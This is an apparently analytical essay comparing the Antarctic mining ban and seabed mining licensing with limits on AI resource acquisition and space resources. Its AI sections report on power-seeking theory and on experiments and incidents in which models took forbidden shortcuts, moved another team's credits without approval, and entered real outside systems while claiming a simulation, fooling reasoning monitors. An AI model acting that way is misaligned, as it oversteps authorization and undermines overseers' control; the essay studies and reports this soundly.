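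The two approaches differ more over who has to justify a project. Under Sullivan's rule, a mining company would have to overcome a general presumption against disturbing an asteroid. Likavčan would judge each project separately. That suits scientific missions, the paper's main concern, but it is less suited to mining, because every project can look harmless while the rest of the asteroid belt remains untouched.

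## The mining ban in Antarctica and the dispute over the deep seabed

The UN talks on space resources have not closed any area to miners, but governments have closed all of Antarctica. Mining there has been illegal under international law since 1998, however careful the operator, which makes the rule a class ban. On the seabed beyond national waters, an international body instead licenses companies to explore for metals. One of those companies is now asking the United States, rather than that body, for permission to mine.

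### A convention to permit mining

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves the area south of 60°S for peaceful purposes and freezes the territorial claims of seven countries. It does not deal with mining. According to *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, a chapter of a US State Department handbook, negotiators discussed the subject and decided it was premature. By 1970 prospecting companies were asking whether they could survey the surrounding ocean. In 1973 the drilling ship *Glomar Challenger* found methane and ethane in the Ross Sea, a discovery that Rothwell (1990), in *The Antarctic Treaty System*, calls the catalyst for action.

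The Antarctic Treaty's Consultative Parties, the states that make decisions under it, include its original signatories and others with substantial research programmes in Antarctica. In 1977 they urged their nationals not to explore for or exploit minerals while governments worked out a permanent arrangement. Formal talks began in 1982 and produced the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities in June 1988.

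The convention would have allowed mining in Antarctica under strict conditions. Each area would have stayed closed until a commission opened it. A committee of ten states, including any that claimed the area, would then have approved or rejected each operator's plans. Nobody could have gone ahead without enough information to judge that the work would not significantly harm air, water, wildlife or climate. Operators would also have been liable for environmental damage even if not at fault. The rules for prospecting were looser. A company could have looked for promising areas, and drilled up to 25 metres into rock, without an approved management scheme.

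### Why Australia and France refused

On 22 May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that his government would not sign the convention. The government wanted no mining at all, but under the convention a state could block mining only case by case. Hawke explained in *Transcript of Joint News Conference with Senator the Hon Gareth Evans QC* (1989) that Australia could not sign and also declare that it would veto every mine, because such a reservation would contradict the purpose of the agreement.

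Hawke cited growing concern for the environment and the oil spill in Alaska, where the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had run aground two months earlier. Domestic politics also mattered. The Strategist's *Antarctic environmental anniversary a reminder that diplomacy is key to regional security* reports that environmentalists were pressing the government hard and that the spill led the opposition leader, John Howard, to oppose signing as well. France, the first country to express doubts, joined Australia in seeking a ban.

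The refusal was a gamble because states had agreed to hold off mining only while they worked towards a convention. When a journalist asked Hawke what would happen if Australia ended up with neither a convention nor a moratorium, he replied that "there are risks in all strategies". Two of his ministers had previously favoured signing. According to Hansard (1989), the British government told Parliament in July that the convention was still the best way to protect Antarctica and that Britain intended to ratify it. That was a reasonable position at the time, since the convention existed and the ban was only an aspiration.

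Australia and France had unusual leverage because the convention could not take effect without the states that claimed territory, though Rothwell notes that some lawyers disputed this. The French prime minister, Michel Rocard, promised a joint diplomatic campaign, according to the June 1989 newspaper report *Crusader claims Ice support*. In February 1990 New Zealand, another claimant, set ratification aside, a decision that Hawke (1990) welcomed. No state ever ratified the convention. In October 1991 governments adopted the Environmental Protocol, which bans mining.

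### What the ban contains

Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) consists of a single sentence: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The ban covers prospecting as well as extraction, and it applies to deposits nobody has found yet.

The Protocol also forbids reservations, so a government cannot join while exempting itself from the ban. Each party must take measures to ensure compliance, including laws and enforcement. The United States had already made it illegal in 1990 to take part in Antarctic mining, finance it or knowingly assist it. An American bank could break that law by funding another country's mine in Antarctica.

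If two parties disagree about what Article 7 allows and cannot agree within 12 months on how to settle the dispute, either can take it to the International Court of Justice or an arbitral tribunal, depending on which they have accepted. Neither body may rule on territorial claims in such a case. COSPAR has no comparable procedure for disputes over planetary protection.

The Antarctic Treaty also lets Consultative Parties inspect one another without notice. These inspections were originally meant to verify that nobody was using the continent for military purposes, and the Protocol applies them to environmental rules. Observers may enter stations and examine equipment, ships, aircraft and records. Their reports go to all the parties and then to the public. States outside the Protocol are harder to restrain, since under it the parties can do little more than draw a government's attention to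 what its ships or companies are doing.

### The ban does not expire in 2048

The Antarctic mining ban has no end date, although many people believe it ends in 2048. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) traces the mistake to a clause that lets a Consultative Party request a review conference 50 years after the Protocol took effect. Nothing happens automatically in 2048, and a conference takes place only if a Party requests one.

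Article 25 of the Protocol provides two ways to change the ban:

| | Ordinary amendment, possible at any time | Review conference, available from January 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a change | All Consultative Parties must agree | A majority of all parties must agree, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991 |
| Bringing it into force | All Consultative Parties must ratify it | Three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties must ratify it, including all 26 from 1991 |
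| Lifting the mining ban | A binding system for regulating mining must be in force | The amendment must include such a system |

The review route makes a change easier to adopt, since 20 of the original 26 states could outvote the other six, but not much easier to bring into force, since each of the 26 can still block it by not ratifying. States that became Consultative Parties after 1991 lose their individual veto under this route.

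The last row describes the most unusual safeguard. Before lifting the ban in Article 7, governments would have to agree on when mining is acceptable and under what conditions, while protecting the interests of both the states that claim territory and those that reject the claims. They spent six years negotiating such a system in the 1980s, and it failed within a year.

However, if a review conference adopts a change to Article 7 and the change does not take effect within three years, any party may leave the Protocol by giving two years' notice. If a conference adopted an amendment in 2048, a dissatisfied state could therefore leave in 2053. No state can create this right to leave alone, because the conference must first adopt an amendment. But a large majority could weaken the ban even if a few holdouts stopped the amendment from taking effect, since any party could then leave.

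The parties have tried to correct the misunderstanding that the ban expires in 2048. They reaffirmed the ban in 2016 and again in Helsinki in 2023. The US embassy told Daily Maverick (2024) that the ban does not expire in 2048 "or any other year", and that three-quarters of the Consultative Parties had co-sponsored the Helsinki text. Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* makes the fair point that officials who celebrate the ban tend not to mention that states can still review it. The misunderstanding could do harm, because a government that expects mining to become legal in 2048 has a reason to start looking for deposits now.

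### Why nobody has mined Antarctica

The main reason is probably that mining there would lose money. CSIS's *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica*, an analysis from a Washington research institute, cites a geologist's 2018 estimate that oil would have to sell for more than $200 a barrel to be worth extracting. It gives the record price as $150, set in 2008. Ice up to three miles thick covers over 98% of the land. Sea ice keeps even heavy icebreakers out of much of the surrounding ocean for most of the year, and icebergs threaten any platform in the water. The region has no commercial ports or hospitals, and only about 5,000 people live there even at the height of summer.

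The Protocol did not create these natural obstacles to mining. The ice was there before the ban, and a better drilling method or a much higher oil price could make mining more attractive without any change in the law. CSIS considers the natural obstacles far more important than the legal ones, which governments could remove.

The law still makes mining harder. Because the treaty freezes territorial claims, no government can grant a company secure title to a deposit, so a competitor could drill beside it. Inspectors could also see what the company was doing and publish their findings. The treaty's negotiators wanted to prevent territorial conflict and verify disarmament, and they discouraged mining largely by accident.

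The small number of operators is partly luck and partly policy. National research programmes run the stations, and any mine would need ships, aircraft and buildings that their staff would probably notice. A private company would also risk damage to its reputation and campaigns by environmental groups against its products. CSIS acknowledges that a state-owned company that cared little about either might accept the expense for strategic reasons. The ban has never had to stop an operator that was determined to mine and could make a profit.

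### When research looks like prospecting

The exception for scientific research is the easiest part of the ban to exploit. Geologists study Antarctica's rocks with some of the same methods that companies use to look for oil. In discussions before the ban, governments recognised that some research was almost indistinguishable from prospecting. The difference was that research organisers had to give other countries advance notice and make their observations freely available.

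In February 2020 a Russian firm announced that it had found more than 500 billion barrels of potential hydrocarbon resources in the Southern Ocean. The figure is an estimate of what might be there, not of what could be extracted profitably. Campaigners protested in Cape Town in January 2023, when the Russian ship *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky* called there. British MPs examined the firm's claim in 2024, and the chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee raised it in a hearing in February 2026.

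CSIS reports that no country, including Russia, has taken any action to begin commercial extraction. The announcement does not by itself prove a breach of Article 7, but it shows why the exception for scientific research is hard to police. An inspector can recognise a production platform, but the legality of a seismic survey can depend on how its sponsors intend to use the data. Publishing the data promptly would help, although it can also guide future miners.

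Relations among the treaty's members have worsened over a dispute unrelated to minerals. Walters (2026), in *Hiroshima to Hazyview diplomacy cracks*, reported in June that the members had split between the Global North and the Global South over Leonid Pshenichnov, a detained marine biologist. The parties police the mining ban themselves, and they will find it harder to resolve suspicions about a survey if they no longer trust one another.

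### Licensing the deep seabed

Governments chose from the start to regulate mining on the deep seabed. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, seabed minerals beyond national jurisdiction are the common heritage of humankind, an idea the Moon Agreement also adopted. The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, manages these minerals and gives exploration contracts to companies and agencies sponsored by a state. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), the Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts. Many are for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, where companies want to collect metal-rich nodules from the ocean floor.

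The Authority's members again failed to agree on rules for commercial mining at their annual session in July 2026, dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reported. A group that campaigns against seabed mining counts more than 40 governments that support a moratorium until scientists know more about the environmental risks. They include the governments of Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom.

The United States never joined the convention and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits under that law, including for areas beyond national jurisdiction. China, which holds exploration contracts from the Authority, questioned whether this was consistent with international law, according to The Strategist's *Undersea mining push could echo in Antarctica*.

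The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, announced soon after the order that it would seek permission to mine through an American subsidiary. Two other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, explore under contracts with the Authority. The Authority's council asked its legal and technical commission to investigate possible breaches by contractors, and the two sponsored subsidiaries took the Authority to court. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes these as the first contentious cases before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The chamber issued provisional orders on 18 July 2026 but has not yet decided the cases.

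That same month, the Authority extended the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary's exploration contract, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026). The parent company could therefore stay in the international system through its subsidiary while asking the US government for permission to work outside it.

The American process has moved faster. In August the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) published The Metals Company's combined application for an exploration licence and a commercial permit, according to the company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). Conservation groups sued on 30 September over NOAA's certification of an exploration application from the company. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International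 Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) alleges that officials withheld studies the public was entitled to see. In November the company said it expected NOAA's decision by mid-December, and its shares rose 13% that morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

Others are following. Deep Sea Minerals Corp. said in June that its own exploration application had passed an early review by NOAA (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*).

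### Before or after the investors

Companies were asking about prospecting in Antarctica two decades before mining was banned there, and their interest led governments to negotiate. The negotiations first produced a system for permitting mines. The ban came later, when campaigners and two governments decided that the system was too permissive.

It mattered more that nobody had invested much in Antarctic mining. In the 1980s experts still thought the deposits were too small and too expensive to exploit. No company held a licence that a ban would cancel, and no government was relying on the revenue. Hawke faced opposition from other governments that wanted the convention, but he did not have to compensate an industry.

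Supporters of a seabed moratorium are in a weaker position. Contractors have already paid for surveys and equipment, and their shareholders expect a return. Nauru and Tonga have committed themselves to a company that wants to mine. A pause might once have done these groups little harm, but it now threatens their plans. Years of delay over the rules have not stopped the investment, and they have given companies an argument for going elsewhere.

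Timing explains only part of the difference. Nodules on the Pacific floor are easier to reach than oil under Antarctic sea ice, and the United States is bound by the Antarctic Protocol but not by the law of the sea convention. US law also bans Antarctic mining but provides for seabed permits. The Strategist's concern that the American push to mine the seabed could spread to Antarctica is politically plausible, but Congress would first have to change the law, and the government would have to break or leave the Protocol.

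If the 1988 convention on Antarctic mining had taken effect, companies could have prospected for decades afterward and lobbied the commission to open the best areas. Most would probably have found nothing worth mining, but a government that proposed a complete ban in 2026 would still have had to persuade them, and the states sponsoring them, to write off what they had spent.

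## Limits on what AI systems may acquire on Earth

Companies already let AI systems act for them by spending money, renting computing capacity and logging in to other people's computers. Governments could still limit what these systems may acquire for themselves before businesses depend on such acquisitions, as they did with mining in Antarctica. But almost any task could give an AI system a reason to acquire resources, while a mining company looks for minerals only when it expects a profit.

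### Why a chess robot might steal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the classic argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources unless their builders prevent it. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference lecture, gives the example of a robot built only to play chess. More energy and computing time would help it win more games, and its goal gives it no reason to care who loses those resources. It would also resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off.

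In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this argument as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the thesis into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions. At each step an agent chooses an action in every region, and the resources it holds determine which actions are available. Its total score is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region:

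U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent picks the feasible plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes that region's term.

Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, can extract resources from it at no lasting cost, and can use them to get a better result elsewhere than it could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then extracts resources from the region. The agent's indifference therefore does not protect the region. Caring about it slightly may not protect it either, because the result still holds if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's own state could add to the agent's score.

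They illustrate this with a toy world in which every region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It scores points for each 1 that remains at the end, and a 1 is worth more in some regions than in others.

An invented example has two regions of four bits each. People live in the first region, whose bits do not affect the agent's score. The second starts as four 0s, and each 1 there is worth a point. The agent can burn all four bits in the first region to turn every 0 in the second into a 1, for a score of 4. If it left the first region alone, it would have to burn two bits in the second to change the other two, and would score only 2. It therefore burns every bit in the region where people live, although its goal has nothing to do with them.

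Richer resources elsewhere would not necessarily protect the first region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that an agent can take from both places, so the people are safe only if stripping their region would use more resources than it yields. They think this is unlikely on Earth, where an average square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day.

### What an off-limits rule changes

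Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest either building systems that do not maximize a goal in this way, or choosing goals that give a system the right incentives in the places where people live. They do not consider off-limits rules, but one is easy to add to the invented example. If the agent may not touch the first region, its best score falls from 4 to 2.

The rule removes actions but does not change the agent's goal. The agent would still gain up to 2 points from any permitted action that gave it the same energy indirectly, such as paying someone else to burn the bits. Omohundro similarly warned that if people tried to stop a system from modifying itself, the system would treat the barriers as "problems to solve".

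A company has the same incentive to look for loopholes in a mining ban, but a court can fine the company and imprison its directors. Those penalties would do little to deter a software agent, so a limit on AI systems has to work through the people who run them, barriers the systems cannot cross, or training that changes what they try to do.

### Doubts about the thesis

Critics mostly accept that resources are useful but dispute what follows. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Anyone arguing that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity would have to show that these systems lack such restraint and would seek power on an enormous scale. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments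 do not establish this.

One of his reasons is that language models understand moral considerations well. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not, citing the harm. However, a good answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of good conduct. The AI company Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 engaged in price-fixing in a business test, although the model had previously described the practice as unethical.

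Two other philosophers also doubt how much the thesis can predict. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, argues that an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards preserving those desires and leaving less to chance, but does not find that most of the other tendencies on Bostrom's list follow. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may not help much with prediction.

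The mathematical result is compatible with these doubts because it applies only to an agent that finds the best possible plan, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge no practical system can do. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems take more than they need. Limits on acquisition can also be worthwhile even if AI systems don't threaten humanity, since a system that empties one company's account has done enough harm to justify a rule.

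### What recent models do

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven leading models in charge of a simulated server and gave them 2,800 maintenance tasks in all. One task was to create an account that let an auditor read the logs. A model that also gave itself unrestricted control of the machine would count as seeking power. After correcting their automated judges' verdicts against human ones, Azarm and colleagues estimated that models sought power in between 0 and about 5% of cases. When the researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, the test caught every case, so an insensitive test is unlikely to explain the low rates.

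In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested how circumstances change this behaviour. They gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a cloud service was about to run out of budget. The model could scale the service down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

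The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models from Google accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. In the basic version, with a forbidden shortcut and a working official procedure, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, models took it in 37 of 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

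Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues read the transcripts and confirmed 83 cases in which a model took a shortcut that broke the rules. In 69 of these, the model had already opened a document that set out the rule. One model, GLM-5.1, moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

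The results suggest that a written rule helps but does not remove the incentive to break it. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. A reminder of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, and so did an approved way to report the problem. Most of the remaining violations involved the budget task, where a single transfer would solve the whole problem.

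These were short exercises in artificial offices, and developers have released newer models since. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also found no direct evidence that the models were planning strategically against their users. The models were finishing an assigned job, as in the situation Omohundro described, but on a much smaller scale.

### Who has to obey

Existing and proposed limits cover at least four classes of resource. Some bind people and organisations, while others act on the AI system itself.

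| Class | Who or what the limit acts on | How a breach might show | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Governments, chip owners and developers | Chip records, electricity use, inspections | Draft international agreement |
| Money and property | Courts, public bodies and companies | Ownership and company records | Law in several US states, bills in others |
| Nuclear launch decisions | Governments | Perhaps no visible sign before a crisis | National policy and political commitments |
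| Outside computer systems | The AI system and its developer | Activity logs and automated monitors | Company rules, alongside computer-crime law |

### Computing power

Compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems, is the easiest of the four to measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to restrict it. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The draft therefore bans the largest runs as a class and allows mid-sized ones conditionally.

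The cap is strict. According to Scher and colleagues, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed maximum. They chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

Inspectors would look for the hardware. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers, so governments could track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

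A rough calculation shows what this limit would achieve. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 63 million seconds

The same chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. The hardware limit would therefore make it slow to break the ban in secret, but would do much less to stop people from skipping approval for medium-sized runs.

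The cap also gets weaker over time because better methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computing. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research, but research would be far harder to police than chips. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

The draft mainly limits what people may build, and it places its obligations on governments. But tracking chips would also make it harder for a finished AI system to gather computing power for itself, since someone would have to account for every large cluster. A system that rented a few chips at each of many sites could stay below the threshold at every one, unless the rental companies compared customer lists.

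### Money and property

Several US states have tried to settle whether an AI system can own anything. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from legal personhood. Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) explains that AI systems could not own property or hold a decision-making role in a company. If an AI system caused harm, its user or developer would be responsible. The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants courts to be able to identify the person at fault rather than "some machine that somebody hid behind".

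Idaho enacted a law against AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. In June, The Regulatory Review listed bills as pending in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington, Missouri and Tennessee, but AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor had already signed one in April.

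Supporters see these laws as common sense. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill said in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would". The Regulatory Review objects that the laws are premature and permanently close a question that research on AI might reopen. The laws are less final than that, because a state legislature can repeal its own statute, which is much easier than lifting the mining ban in Antarctica.

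The laws have a more practical weakness, which is that they prevent an AI system from holding legal title but not from controlling assets that belong to somebody else. If a system trades through its owner's brokerage account and the owner approves whatever it proposes, every record will show a human investor. A ban on decision-making roles has the same problem when a director signs what the software recommends. Officials would rely on the owner to disclose the arrangement, much as the FAA relied on Beresheet's suppliers to declare their cargo.

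Making the user or developer responsible does more to limit acquisition, because they then have money at stake and a reason to supervise the system. This works less well if they have few assets or cannot tell what the system has done.

### Nuclear weapons

For nuclear weapons, the limit applies to the authority to use them rather than to ownership. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress later endorsed human control in a statement of policy. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use these weapons.

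These commitments bind at most the governments that made them, and the statement by Biden and Xi was not a treaty. Inspectors cannot check them because states keep the design of their command systems secret. Other countries might learn of a breach only during a crisis, or never. The commitments are still somewhat credible because leaders have little reason to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. Space agencies followed planetary protection out of similar self-interest.

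The incentive could weaken if leaders feared that an enemy's first strike would leave them no time to decide. A commitment limited to the final decision would also leave room for AI in earlier steps. If an AI system warns of incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond, the president formally makes the choice, but the system may have largely determined it. The American wording covers this case better than the joint statement because it includes the actions that inform the decision.

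### Other people's computers

Developers also write rules for the models themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, rules out accumulating computing power, data or login credentials as a goal in its own right. Anthropic's constitution instructs its Claude models not to seek power in unauthorized ways. These rules make access conditional on a task legitimately requiring it, and the model usually has to judge whether the task does.

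OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company isolates models during research. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI trains its most advanced models in environments with no internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds.

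An AI system without a network connection cannot act on outside systems, but this safeguard works only if the connection is really missing. In September 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. The instructions also did not specify which systems the exercise covered.

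The models misjudged the boundary in different ways. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real, and tried to obtain money for something it needed for its task. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the system was real, its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the same model were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown individual pieces of the evidence without the earlier context.

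Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. A third, internal model investigated whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. This model stopped when it discovered its mistake, but in most of the reruns it kept going.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. It now attributes them to the models' biased reasoning, which favoured whatever conclusion let them continue, and to their recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. This fits the pattern in the office experiments, except that these incidents affected real companies.

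Opus 4.7 attacked far less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorization, so clearer instructions would probably have reduced its attacks. They would have had less effect on Mythos 5, because a model that mistakes the real internet for a simulation can break a rule against entering real systems while stating that it is following the rule. COSPAR's policy on Icy Worlds suggests a safer default, which is to treat a doubtful system as real until there is good evidence that it is not. The drawback is that models would sometimes refuse to continue with genuine simulations.

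Anthropic also had trouble detecting the breaches. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January 2026, which staff found only in August. A later search of about 481 million found nothing else of similar severity. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated. New monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. An inspector should therefore judge a system's actions separately from its explanation of them.

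Newer models do better, but not well enough to rely on the rule alone. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply to real systems, because the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

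Computer-crime laws already prohibit people from breaking into systems, but they usually require intent, which is hard to establish when a model goes outside a test environment that its developer believed was sealed. For now, the companies that train the models write most of the rules that apply directly to the models, and they are usually the first to know when a model breaks one.

### The case for letting AI systems own things

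The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think that denying AI systems property could make conflict more likely. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they consider capable systems whose goals differ from people's. If people can switch off such a system or take what it has at any time, it has a reason to attack first, and people who expect this have a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that both sides could gain from trade and would lose those gains by fighting.

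Suppose, for example, that trade is worth 10 units a year to an AI system, and that it values each year's trade at 90% of the previous year's. Continued peace is then worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100 units to it, so it does better by trading as long as it expects to gain less than 100 units by force.

The most serious objection is that this condition may not last. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, agents trade only while trade brings them more than they could get by taking resources. A much more powerful system could seize more and would need less from people, so it would have less reason to trade. Property rights might therefore prevent conflict with systems about as powerful as humans, but would offer little protection against much stronger ones.

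Critics also point out that laws restrain people partly because each person is limited and needs others' help to gain power. An AI system could copy itself and coordinate the copies, so a small holding might grow into a large one before anyone noticed. Defenders answer that the copies would have to pay for their own computing and compete with each other for the same work. That would slow their growth while computing is expensive, but less so as it gets cheaper.

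Ownership would also give an AI system a lawful way to buy the computing power that Scher and colleagues want to restrict. But a legislature could let AI systems earn and spend money while keeping large computing clusters off limits to them, much as people may own many kinds of property but may not mine in Antarctica.

The experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues lend some support to Salib and Goldstein. Models broke the rules far more often when the permitted procedure was blocked, which suggests that closing every lawful route to a resource can encourage unlawful ones. But the models were pursuing tasks people had given them, and an approved way to report being stuck reduced violations without giving the models any property.

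## Proposals to keep space resources from advanced AI

On Earth, an AI system usually has to get more energy or metal from someone who already owns it and may notice, but almost nothing beyond Earth has an owner. Some philosophers and AI researchers therefore want governments to restrict the use of space resources before advanced AI makes them easy to reach.

### How a temporary lead could become permanent

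The philosopher William MacAskill makes the case in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. His argument has four steps:

1. AI systems may begin to improve AI themselves, causing an "intelligence explosion" that makes it easy to settle space.
2. Nobody owns the resources of the Solar System, so the country or company with the best technology could take them first.
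3. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives, so whoever captured it could outgrow every rival without fighting a war.
4. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the Solar System, and their first allocation could last for a very long time.

MacAskill concludes that governments should consider delaying large-scale extraction and settlement. He presents his proposals as untested ideas, some of which may do harm.

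The billionfold figure is easy to check. The Earth has a radius *R* of about 6,371 km and orbits at a distance *d* of about 150 million km, so it catches this share of the Sun's light:

πR² ÷ 4πd² ≈ 1 in 2.2 billion

The first step, the arrival of superintelligence, is much less certain than the later ones, which depend on it. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) expect self-copying space probes within some years of strong superintelligence, but they assume without argument that superintelligence will arrive.

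Whether a lead becomes permanent also depends on how fast the leader grows. Suppose two countries double their holdings at the same rate, but one starts a year earlier. If holdings double every year, the leader ends up with two-thirds of the resources. If holdings double every month, the leader has 2¹², or 4,096, times as much as its rival and ends up with more than 99.9% of the resources. With slower growth, the leader could keep its rival out only by claiming resources it was not yet using.

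MacAskill worries mainly about countries and companies, but an AI system outside anyone's control would have the same opportunity. He also considers a milder outcome, in which an AI that cares somewhat about people takes power without violence, leaves them the Earth and keeps the resources outside the Solar System.

### Thirty doublings

A billionfold increase takes about 30 doublings, or about 600 years at the 3.5% annual growth that Elvis and Milligan assumed for their one-eighth principle. However, the economist Robin Hanson, whom Bostrom and colleagues cite, has argued that the economy could double every year or even every month after machines reach human-level intelligence.

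| Time to double | Time for a billionfold increase | Time from one-eighth used to everything used |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 600 years | 60 years |
| 1 year | 30 years | 3 years |
| 6 months | 15 years | 18 months |
| 1 month | 2.5 years | 3 months |

If resource use doubled every year, the one-eighth proposal would give three years' warning instead of 60. Governments spent twice that long negotiating the Antarctic mining convention, which then failed. Keeping the 60-year warning at that growth rate would mean lowering the limit from one-eighth of the total to 1 part in 2⁶⁰, or about a billionth of a billionth, which is close to a ban.

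These dates are not forecasts. The calculation starts from all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is about 9,000 times as much energy as people currently use. Starting from current use would add 13 doublings. Transport would also slow growth. With present propulsion, a spacecraft takes more than half a year to reach Mars and often years to reach the asteroid belt, so an industry spread across the Solar System could hardly double every month.

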